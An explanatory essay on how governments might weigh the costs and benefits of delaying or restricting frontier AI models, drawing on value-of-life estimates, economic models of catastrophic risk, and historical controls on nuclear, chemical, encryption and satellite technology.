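The $13 million is a value of a statistical life, the amount governments use to value preventing one death on average by slightly reducing many people's risk. Economists estimate it from what people pay for products such as smoke alarms, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to avoid one death on average. According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, $11.8 million was the US Department of Transportation's main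 figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The department planned to update it every year for changes in prices and real incomes, according to Putnam and Coes (2021), in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*. The $13 million is a round figure that allows for the rise since then.

The dollar value placed on a life is partly a political choice. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission used to value a child's life at twice an adult's. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the agency went back to a single value for all ages.

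A bigger problem is that the figure comes from small risks. Someone who would run a 1-in-10,000 risk for $1,180 would not agree to certain death for $11.8 million, and no market shows what people would pay to keep civilisation going. The American judge Richard Posner faced this problem when he assessed a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he priced a human life at $50,000, doubled the total to allow for future people, and arrived at $600 trillion for human extinction. He concluded that the experiment had a net cost of $100 million. At the Department of Transportation's price, his figure for extinction would have been more than 200 times as large. Posner also had to guess the accelerator's benefits, which he called "difficult, maybe impossible" to determine.

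### Measuring the benefits

AI's benefits are easier to find than a particle accelerator's, but the available measurements don't fit neatly into the formula.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If a million researchers saved that much for 48 weeks a year, at $60 an hour, the time would be worth about $20 billion. This is only an illustration, and the true value could be lower or higher. The scientists estimated their own savings, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hours saved on reading and coding may therefore just lengthen the queue for the laboratory. But if one of those hours leads to a new antibiotic, it would be worth far more than $60.

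The benefits of AI in medicine can be measured in lives rather than hours. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reported that its diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. The cases were simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether more patients survived. A better diagnosis saves a life only when a treatment exists, the patient gets it in time, and the doctor wouldn't have found the problem anyway. Officials would need to know how often all three conditions hold to put the result into the formula.

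Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom that came with it, the gain is about 0.6%. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.3% is about $90 billion. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are starting to appear but are "debatable and not large". A 30-day delay to one model wouldn't undo the construction, so it would be a mistake to count $90 billion, or a twelfth of it, as the loss to users.

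In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity growth was still small and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, and models have improved since.

It would be unfair to conclude from the benefits measured so far that strict controls would give up little, because the harms in that comparison are forecasts. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of the million-death example, so officials who count only what has already happened would have to leave such a catastrophe out. If they include the possible harms of future models, they also have to include the possible benefits. GDP will miss some of those benefits, since a patient who lives another ten years may add little to national output.

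### How much should a government spend?

Governments can also reduce catastrophic risk by spending money, without holding back any technology. Shulman and Thornley ask how much of this spending ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. They consider only disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), they get a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade.

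They then estimate the costs and benefits of a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Using the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and discounting by 7% a year because the benefits come later, they value those lives at $646 billion. This exceeds the cost even without counting foreigners or future generations. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

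The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. It rests on a judgment that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On the paper's cautious figures, the package must cut risk by about 0.06 points to break even, so someone who puts the entire risk for the decade at 0.05% would have to reject it. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. That part alone would break even with a reduction of less than 0.002 points, which is much easier to defend than the estimate for the whole package.

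Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches far larger sums for AI alone. His starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of that it makes sense to spend depends on what the spending achieves. In its simplest form, his calculation of the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is:

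*effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its level. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones treats these as low-end figures. In his main case, the risk is 1%, half of it can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

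Since nobody knows the true figures, Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. On average, the best amount of safety spending was 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the runs supported at least 1%. But the best amount was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. Jones had no data on how well safety spending works, and it's hard to see how anyone would spend over $2 trillion a year on it. His result supports the claim that the right amount could be very large more strongly than it supports funding any particular programme.

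When a government faces several dangers, averting one can make it less worthwhile to avert another. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck 2017) describes a society with five possible catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, where it may still be best to avert only three. Every large sacrifice makes people poorer, so the next one hurts more. This hardly matters for a delay that costs $4.9 billion, because the American economy is thousands of times larger. It matters a great deal if a government wants to spend 15.8% of GDP on averting an AI catastrophe and then spend more on preventing pandemics.

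### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his example, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones says he made up these risks.) In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption per person, so a 1% risk of losing it is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to keep using AI. If the annual risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is about 12%, and it makes sense to stop at once.

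As people keep using the AI, they get richer and value life more relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption to them. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, no matter how rich people are. They would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve wellbeing, and they would stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

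Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting, compared with a world without advanced AI in which consumption grows by 2% a year:

| Gamma | Growth rises to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With gamma at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely changes the answer, but halving death rates changes it enormously. Longer lives and the risk of extinction are measured in the same units, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer. For a security planner, this suggests that delaying an AI model that cures diseases is much more serious than delaying one that makes offices more efficient.

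I don't want anyone to read the 29% figure as permission to proceed, and neither does Jones, who says the aim isn't to settle whether to shut AI down.

*The AI Dilemma* treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's own risk is the same. Many people would consider extinction far worse, since nobody would be left to recover. The paper's calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden's extension of the paper adds the option of a pause for safety research and allows for growth without advanced AI. Allowing for that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who turn AI down still get richer.

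*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes a similar approach to scientific progress in general, and its result favours going ahead. It estimates that science would have to add 0.12% to mortality in a coming dangerous period to cancel out its historical benefits. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply an increase of between 0.002% and 0.04%, at most a third of that break-even value. The comparison assumes that science stays as beneficial as it has been, and the main calculation looks no further ahead than grandchildren. The break-even value would be much lower for someone who cares equally about people living in a thousand years.

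### Going slower when mistakes are permanent

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how fast to adopt a new technology, rather than whether to adopt it, when people can learn about its dangers over time. In the paper's economic model, the technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, so in the model it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

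In their example, they assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damage of between one and five times an affected industry's output. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. If the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years.

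The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Under those conditions, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. The paper doesn't try to prove that AI meets these conditions, which is the main point in dispute.

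They also assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Gans (2024) objects that people may discover harms mainly through use, in which case faster adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. This is persuasive for frequent, small harms such as bad medical advice, but much less so for an engineered epidemic, where discovering the harm could mean a million deaths. Gans also cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that legal liability would be extended, so uncertainty about the rules can itself hold back useful work.

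Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Their remedies include taxes and a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries use the technology freely while high-risk ones wait. A sandbox would help against AI errors, since a government can allow AI in translation before it allows AI in power stations. It would help less against misuse, because an attacker could use the same model as the translators. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But no company could pay for a $13 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the largest disasters.

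### The deaths that delay would cause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI, argues against long delays in developing it. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

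His simplest calculation takes only a line. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as:

*(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

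That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is often a few months or years, though it can be much longer if the risk is high and falls slowly. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before releasing it widely. He adds that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or into military programmes.

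The mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's calculation of average life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and that most people would refuse to gamble with everyone's life for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations, and in a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that an overall answer would need to include other important factors. The consent objection is harder to answer, because no one gains the right to gamble with other people's lives by calculating average life expectancy.

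Even if one accepts Bostrom's way of counting, it doesn't rule out short delays. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths on its first day, which is an absurdly generous assumption. About 5.1 million people, or roughly 0.06% of the world's population, would then die during a 30-day delay. The delay would still be worth it if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A month's delay to a frontier model that only slightly speeds up medical research would lead to far fewer deaths.

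### When nobody knows the probability

All of these calculations need a probability, and there is no good way to estimate one for an AI catastrophe. Some people conclude that the usual method fails.

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind in 2009, about climate change. Suppose that disasters ten times larger are 20 times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size then adds half as much expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If they are only five times rarer, each increase adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that something similar can happen when people know too little about extreme outcomes and are sufficiently averse to losing everything. The expected loss becomes infinite, so cost-benefit analysis would support paying almost anything to avoid the catastrophe.

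William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this depends on a very strong assumption. As Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* explains, Weitzman assumes societies so afraid of risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a catastrophe. Real societies accept some small risks, such as those from asteroids, rather than give up everything else to remove them. Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but once officials put a limit on the possible loss, the answer depends on that limit, and they have little evidence for choosing one.

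*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) defends a stricter position. If a harm is total and permanent, the loss is in effect infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The argument has some force, because a society that keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. But the principle is hard to apply, because blocking an AI model could also carry a tiny chance of ruin if that model would have helped to stop a pandemic. With a possible infinite loss on both sides, officials can't use the principle to choose. It also doesn't cover disasters that kill thousands or even millions but leave a society able to recover.

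In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, because there are risks on every side. He still thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case when officials can't assign probabilities, the worst case is terrible, and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up too much. But officials have to decide which worst cases to take seriously. Anyone can invent a scenario in which a chatbot ends the world, and officials need to make a rough judgement of probability to rule out the implausible scenarios.

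Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to stop relying on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that there are no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate the risk. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting events that have never happened. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend investing in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better software defences, for example, help whether an attacker uses a frontier model, an old model or no AI at all.

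Their criticism of the numbers is strong, but a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down. If officials in the 30-day example release the model without the delay, they are acting as if the delay would cut the risk by less than 1 in 2,600. Someone also has to decide how much to spend on resilience, and resilience doesn't help much against a disaster with no survivors.

The value placed on a life can also be less certain than the probability of a disaster. The forecasting tournaments mentioned earlier gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI disaster by 2030 that would kill around 800 million people. At $13 million a life, the 30-day delay would be worth its cost if it cut that probability by about 1 in 2 million, a tiny fraction of the lowest estimate. At Posner's $50,000 a life, it would have to cut the probability by about 0.012 percentage points, which is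 more than the lowest estimate. The two values of a life differ by a factor of 260, compared with a factor of 35 for the forecasts.

### Choices that don't need exact numbers

Finding out more before deciding can be worthwhile even when a blanket delay isn't. Suppose officials see a 1% chance that the $60 billion model is dangerous, and a 2% chance that a dangerous model would cause the million-death disaster. The expected loss from releasing it is $2.6 billion. Holding it for 30 days costs $4.9 billion, which is more than the expected loss even if the delay removed all of the danger.

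Suppose a three-day check catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags a tenth of harmless ones. Officials hold a flagged model for the remaining 27 days and release the rest. The check costs users about $490 million, and the longer holds add about $460 million on average. If the extra time is enough to fix a dangerous model, officials avoid $1.3 billion of expected loss at a total cost of about $950 million. Running the check before the planned release date would save users the $490 million.

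Bostrom finds the same advantage in a more elaborate calculation, where the developer launches sooner if tests go well and waits longer if they don't. The advantage depends on somebody acting on the results. If officials would release the model whatever the check found, the three days spent on it would be wasted.

Being able to change course also has value. In Acemoglu and Lensman's calculation, the reason for slow adoption disappears if every industry can switch back after a disaster, and each should then adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. In practice, withdrawing a model after an attack doesn't undo the damage, so reversibility helps most when the early harms are small and someone notices them. A government that makes releases easier to undo can allow more of them, whatever it believes about the odds of a catastrophe.

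Some spending to prevent catastrophes also passes a cost-benefit test without any forecast about AI. Shulman and Thornley point out that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that a pandemic that bad has come about once a century. On those figures, cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures they propose would cost less than that, and most would help whether an outbreak came from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist using a chatbot, so even people who dismiss AI risk have reason to support them.

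Long blocks are much harder to agree on. Holding the $60 billion model back for a year would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a million deaths by nearly half a percentage point. An official who thinks the model carries a 2% risk might consider that reduction achievable, but one who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to allow the release, because even eliminating the risk entirely would not be enough to justify the delay.

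## What did earlier controls on dual-use technology do to civilian use?

Forecasts about AI are uncertain, but governments have restricted other useful technologies for security reasons since the 1940s, and some of those restrictions lasted long enough for people to see their effects. The effects differed widely across nuclear energy, chemicals, encryption and commercial satellites. They depended partly on how dangerous each technology was, but also to a large extent on how governments distinguished peaceful from harmful use.

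### Nuclear energy: technology in exchange for inspection

A reactor that makes electricity or serves researchers also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. The United States first tried to keep the technology secret, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology instead share it for power, medicine and research, while an international agency watched over the material. This approach became known as Atoms for Peace, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. The agency both promotes nuclear energy and inspects it, a combination that the United States gave up at home when it split its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s.

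The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined limits on nuclear weapons with support for civilian nuclear energy. Under UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to acquire one and accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits every member to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article III adds that inspections must avoid hampering economic or technological development.

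India never signed the treaty, and it obtained its key technology before the treaty existed. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. The reactor started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. India had promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", according to the agreement quoted by Abraham and Ramana. On May 18, 1974, it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

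The idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion had some basis. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises to share the benefits of such explosions. But the State Department had told India in 1970 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. India had insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions, and the Canadian agreement had only minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive. So the two sides disagreed about what "peaceful" meant, and the supplier had little power to check how India used the technology.

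By early 1972 Canadian officials had noticed that figures on India's plutonium production had stopped appearing, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had directly warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In August of that year American intelligence put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that India's 1974 test still surprised Washington, partly because the White House had given the subject a low priority. Better bookkeeping might not have revealed a diversion either. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, cites a Canadian regulator's opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

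Canada then stopped supplying fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. Suppliers soon formed a group to agree on common export conditions, because a cut-off achieves little if the customer can buy elsewhere.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's long-term record looks fairly good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, while around 30 countries run nuclear power stations, which supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also helped keep the number down. The treaty has worked best on governments that didn't badly want a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the treaty allows on three months' notice. Accidents and high costs have probably held back civilian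 nuclear power much more than inspections have.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still argue about what Article IV obliges them to share. The United States complained to a treaty conference of "spurious claims by certain states" that others were blocking their legitimate programmes (New Paradigms Forum, *NPT Article IV*). Uranium enrichment is the hardest case, because the centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb if they run for longer. Some proposals would offer AI to other countries in return for a promise of peaceful use, which would lead to the same argument over which capabilities the offer includes.

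### Chemicals: banning the purpose

Governments could not have controlled chemicals the way they controlled plutonium, because too many dangerous chemicals are in ordinary use. Chlorine makes drinking water safe, and was also one of the first poison gases used in the First World War. Phosgene, which killed more soldiers in that war than chlorine did, is used to make common plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the convention lists it. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A company may make a toxic chemical for a peaceful purpose as long as the type and quantity fit that purpose. The rule also covers poisons not yet invented. When attackers used a Novichok nerve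 agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the convention's lists did not include it, but using it as a weapon was already illegal.

Inspectors can't see a purpose, so they need something else to look for. The convention has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals. Its drafters chose them by toxicity, past use in warfare and commercial usefulness, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority that applies the convention. Schedule 1 contains the nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and has the strictest rules. For everything else, inspectors may visit a plant only if it handles more than a set amount each year:

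| Chemicals | Inspection threshold per year |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes |

These figures come from NACWC, which says companies generally have to declare their activities from about a tenth of these amounts. A plant that makes 150 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical has to file a declaration every year but gets no routine inspection. School laboratories, pharmacies and most small factories have nothing to do with the system.

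The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, according to the WTO. According to WFUNA, its members have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023. The main American chemical trade association lobbied for the treaty, which is some evidence that companies found the burden tolerable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much weaker against governments that cheat and against small groups. Syria's government dropped chlorine on its own people after joining. In 1995, before the convention came into force, a cult killed more than a dozen people by releasing a few litres of sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thresholds set in tonnes will catch a country supplying an army, but a cult could stay below them by buying its ingredients in far smaller amounts. With AI, planners worry most about small groups like this one.

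### Encryption: a limit that went out of date

In the 1990s the American government feared that foreign governments and terrorists would encrypt their messages so well that its intelligence agencies could no longer read them. It put most encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. Americans could buy any encryption at home, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad.

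Companies could easily avoid the licence by selling weak encryption. A program scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a detailed study of the policy, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1996, an American undergraduate had done the same in eight days on a single $83,000 machine.

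The government tried to protect ordinary business with exemptions. Banks could use encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and programs that only checked a user's identity were exempt from the munitions list. But many companies didn't know about the exemptions or didn't trust them. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program that checks who is logging in to a network, feared breaking the rules and removed all of its encryption code, including the code it needed to check identities.

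The limits weakened security inside the United States too. The American industry made about half its sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in shops and a weak one on the internet, where foreigners could get it. Downloading was so much easier that more Americans used the weak version.

The National Research Council also heard about a break-in at a multinational company's office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

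Nobody knew how much business the encryption controls cost. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, a range too wide to be much use in setting policy. Companies complained most about unpredictability. One was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had described as a rubber stamp. Officials could keep their reasons for a refusal secret, and no independent body heard appeals. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

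The controls did help national security somewhat. The National Research Council judged that they had slowed the spread of encryption, because American companies dominated the world software market and few foreign rivals built encryption into general-purpose products. But the major powers made their own encryption, which American rules couldn't restrict, and a survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Even the delay is hard to attribute to the rules, since few people used encryption at the time, including Americans, who were free to use it.

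Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government then loosened the limits. In late 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit keys if the manufacturer agreed to develop a way for others to recover them. It dropped that condition in 1998. The same year, a civil liberties group broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In September 1999 the government announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to most customers outside seven countries. Some courts had meanwhile held that an encryption program's source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. A government that tried to stop people from publishing an open-weight model might face a similar challenge, although model weights are less obviously speech because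 no one can read them.

Web servers and browsers kept the ability to use the weak keys for more than 15 years after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. Bugs in many browsers let an attacker who could intercept a connection switch it to a weak key, break the key, and read or change what passed between the user and the website. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains why engineers had wrongly thought it harmless to keep supporting the weak keys: they believed that two modern programs would always choose strong encryption, that hardly any servers still offered the weak kind, and that breaking a key for every connection was too much trouble.

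Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted weak export-grade keys when researchers announced the FREAK flaw. That share later fell to 6.5% as operators fixed their servers. Another 2015 flaw, Logjam, involved a different kind of export-grade key and affected about 8% of the million most popular sites. After a week of preparatory calculation, an attacker could break a single connection in about a minute. A third flaw with the same origin, DROWN, appeared in 2016. InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* reports that 16% of trusted servers were still vulnerable to it at the time of the talk.

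These scans counted exposed servers rather than victims, so the actual damage could have been small. But the people at risk were ordinary customers of shops and banks, many of them American, and they were still at risk long after anyone had a security reason to keep the weak keys.

### Satellites: moving a product onto the weapons list

American companies in the 1990s launched some of their communications satellites on Chinese rockets. When several launches failed, company engineers helped to investigate, and Congress feared that their advice would improve China's missiles, which use similar technology. Congress ordered commercial satellites back onto the munitions list, and the State Department took over control of their exports from the Department of Commerce on March 15, 1999.

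The change of department mattered to buyers. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the Commerce Department had to decide on an application within 120 days and consider whether a foreign company already sold an equivalent product, while the State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign competitors. The State Department's rules also applied to any foreign product containing a controlled American part. Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* says this led the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space to develop a satellite with no American content, which it sold as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American regulations.

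By all accounts, the American share of the satellite market fell, but the figures vary widely. Satellite Today (2000) reported that American manufacturers won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* gives a drop from about 80% of orders in the late 1990s to about 50% in 2000, with no recovery in the following years. The Space Review puts the average share before the change in export controls at 83%, while CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites 63% for 1996 to 1998. Depending on which earlier and later figures are compared, the loss was between 13 and 45 percentage points. Some of this variation is presumably because the sources count different things, such as contracts or sales.

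It's even harder to say how much of the loss the rule caused. The timing suggests that the rule contributed, and so does a European product designed to avoid it. Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, complained in 2010 that such products were drawing customers and good engineers overseas. But world revenue from satellite manufacturing was also falling, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. A shrinking market explains lower sales better than it explains a lower share. A stronger objection is that seven months of orders are weak evidence. A large satellite costs $200 million to $500 million and customers order only a few dozen a year, so a handful of decisions can move the share by many points. A fairer test would compare satellites with similar American products that had stayed under Commerce Department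 rules.

The security benefit is also hard to measure. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that two types of satellite were not purely defence-related and didn't belong on the munitions list. In January 2013, Congress let the president take them off the list, and new rules followed in 2014. Wolf's *Space Export Controls Update* (2014) notes that exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism stayed illegal. So after 15 years, the United States kept the restriction that addressed the original fear and relaxed those on other countries. It could probably have had most of the security benefit in 1999 without making sales to allies so difficult.

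Boeing and Lockheed Martin already sold fighter jets under the same regulations, and Freethink reports that the big manufacturers learned to cope. Small companies that make a single component have a harder time, as did the small software firms that gave up on encryption. An AI rule that requires developers to hire a lawyer and wait a year would likewise do the least damage to the largest developers, which also have the most capable models.

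### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Nuclear inspectors keep count of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and if that much goes missing from a store, inspectors have a chance of noticing. If someone copies the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it work), nothing goes missing, because the original stays in place. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. He doubts that traditional treaties can move fast enough.

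The nuclear comparison fits better before a model exists, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and governments can refuse to export. The comparison also fits models that run only on their developer's computers, since the developer can cut off a customer as Canada could stop delivering reactor fuel to India. But Canada could not take back the plutonium India already had, just as a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it.

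The chemical rules look more promising for AI because they leave most peaceful users alone. They work partly because the quantity of a chemical is a clue to its purpose. A pen factory, for example, has no use for a thousand tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas. A question to a chatbot has no such quantity. A pesticide chemist and a poisoner might type the same sentence, and the poisoner can lie about the reason. Developers can look for patterns across many conversations or ask who the user is, but that means monitoring people far more closely than the convention requires for factories. Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody else sees the questions. A law could still make it a crime to use AI to build a weapon, as the convention's members do for chemicals, but it would mostly take effect after the crime had happened.

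Encryption is the closest technical comparison, since software is also easy to copy. The 40-bit limit had the advantage of being easy to check. Any engineer could tell whether a product exceeded it, and the State Department could confirm this by sending the company test data and a key and checking the encrypted result. AI capability has no such simple measure, and a model may gain abilities after its release when users give it better tools. The cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 at least targets the danger, but it is classified, so a developer can't check its own model against it and may keep the model well below the threshold for the same reason that small software firms left out encryption.

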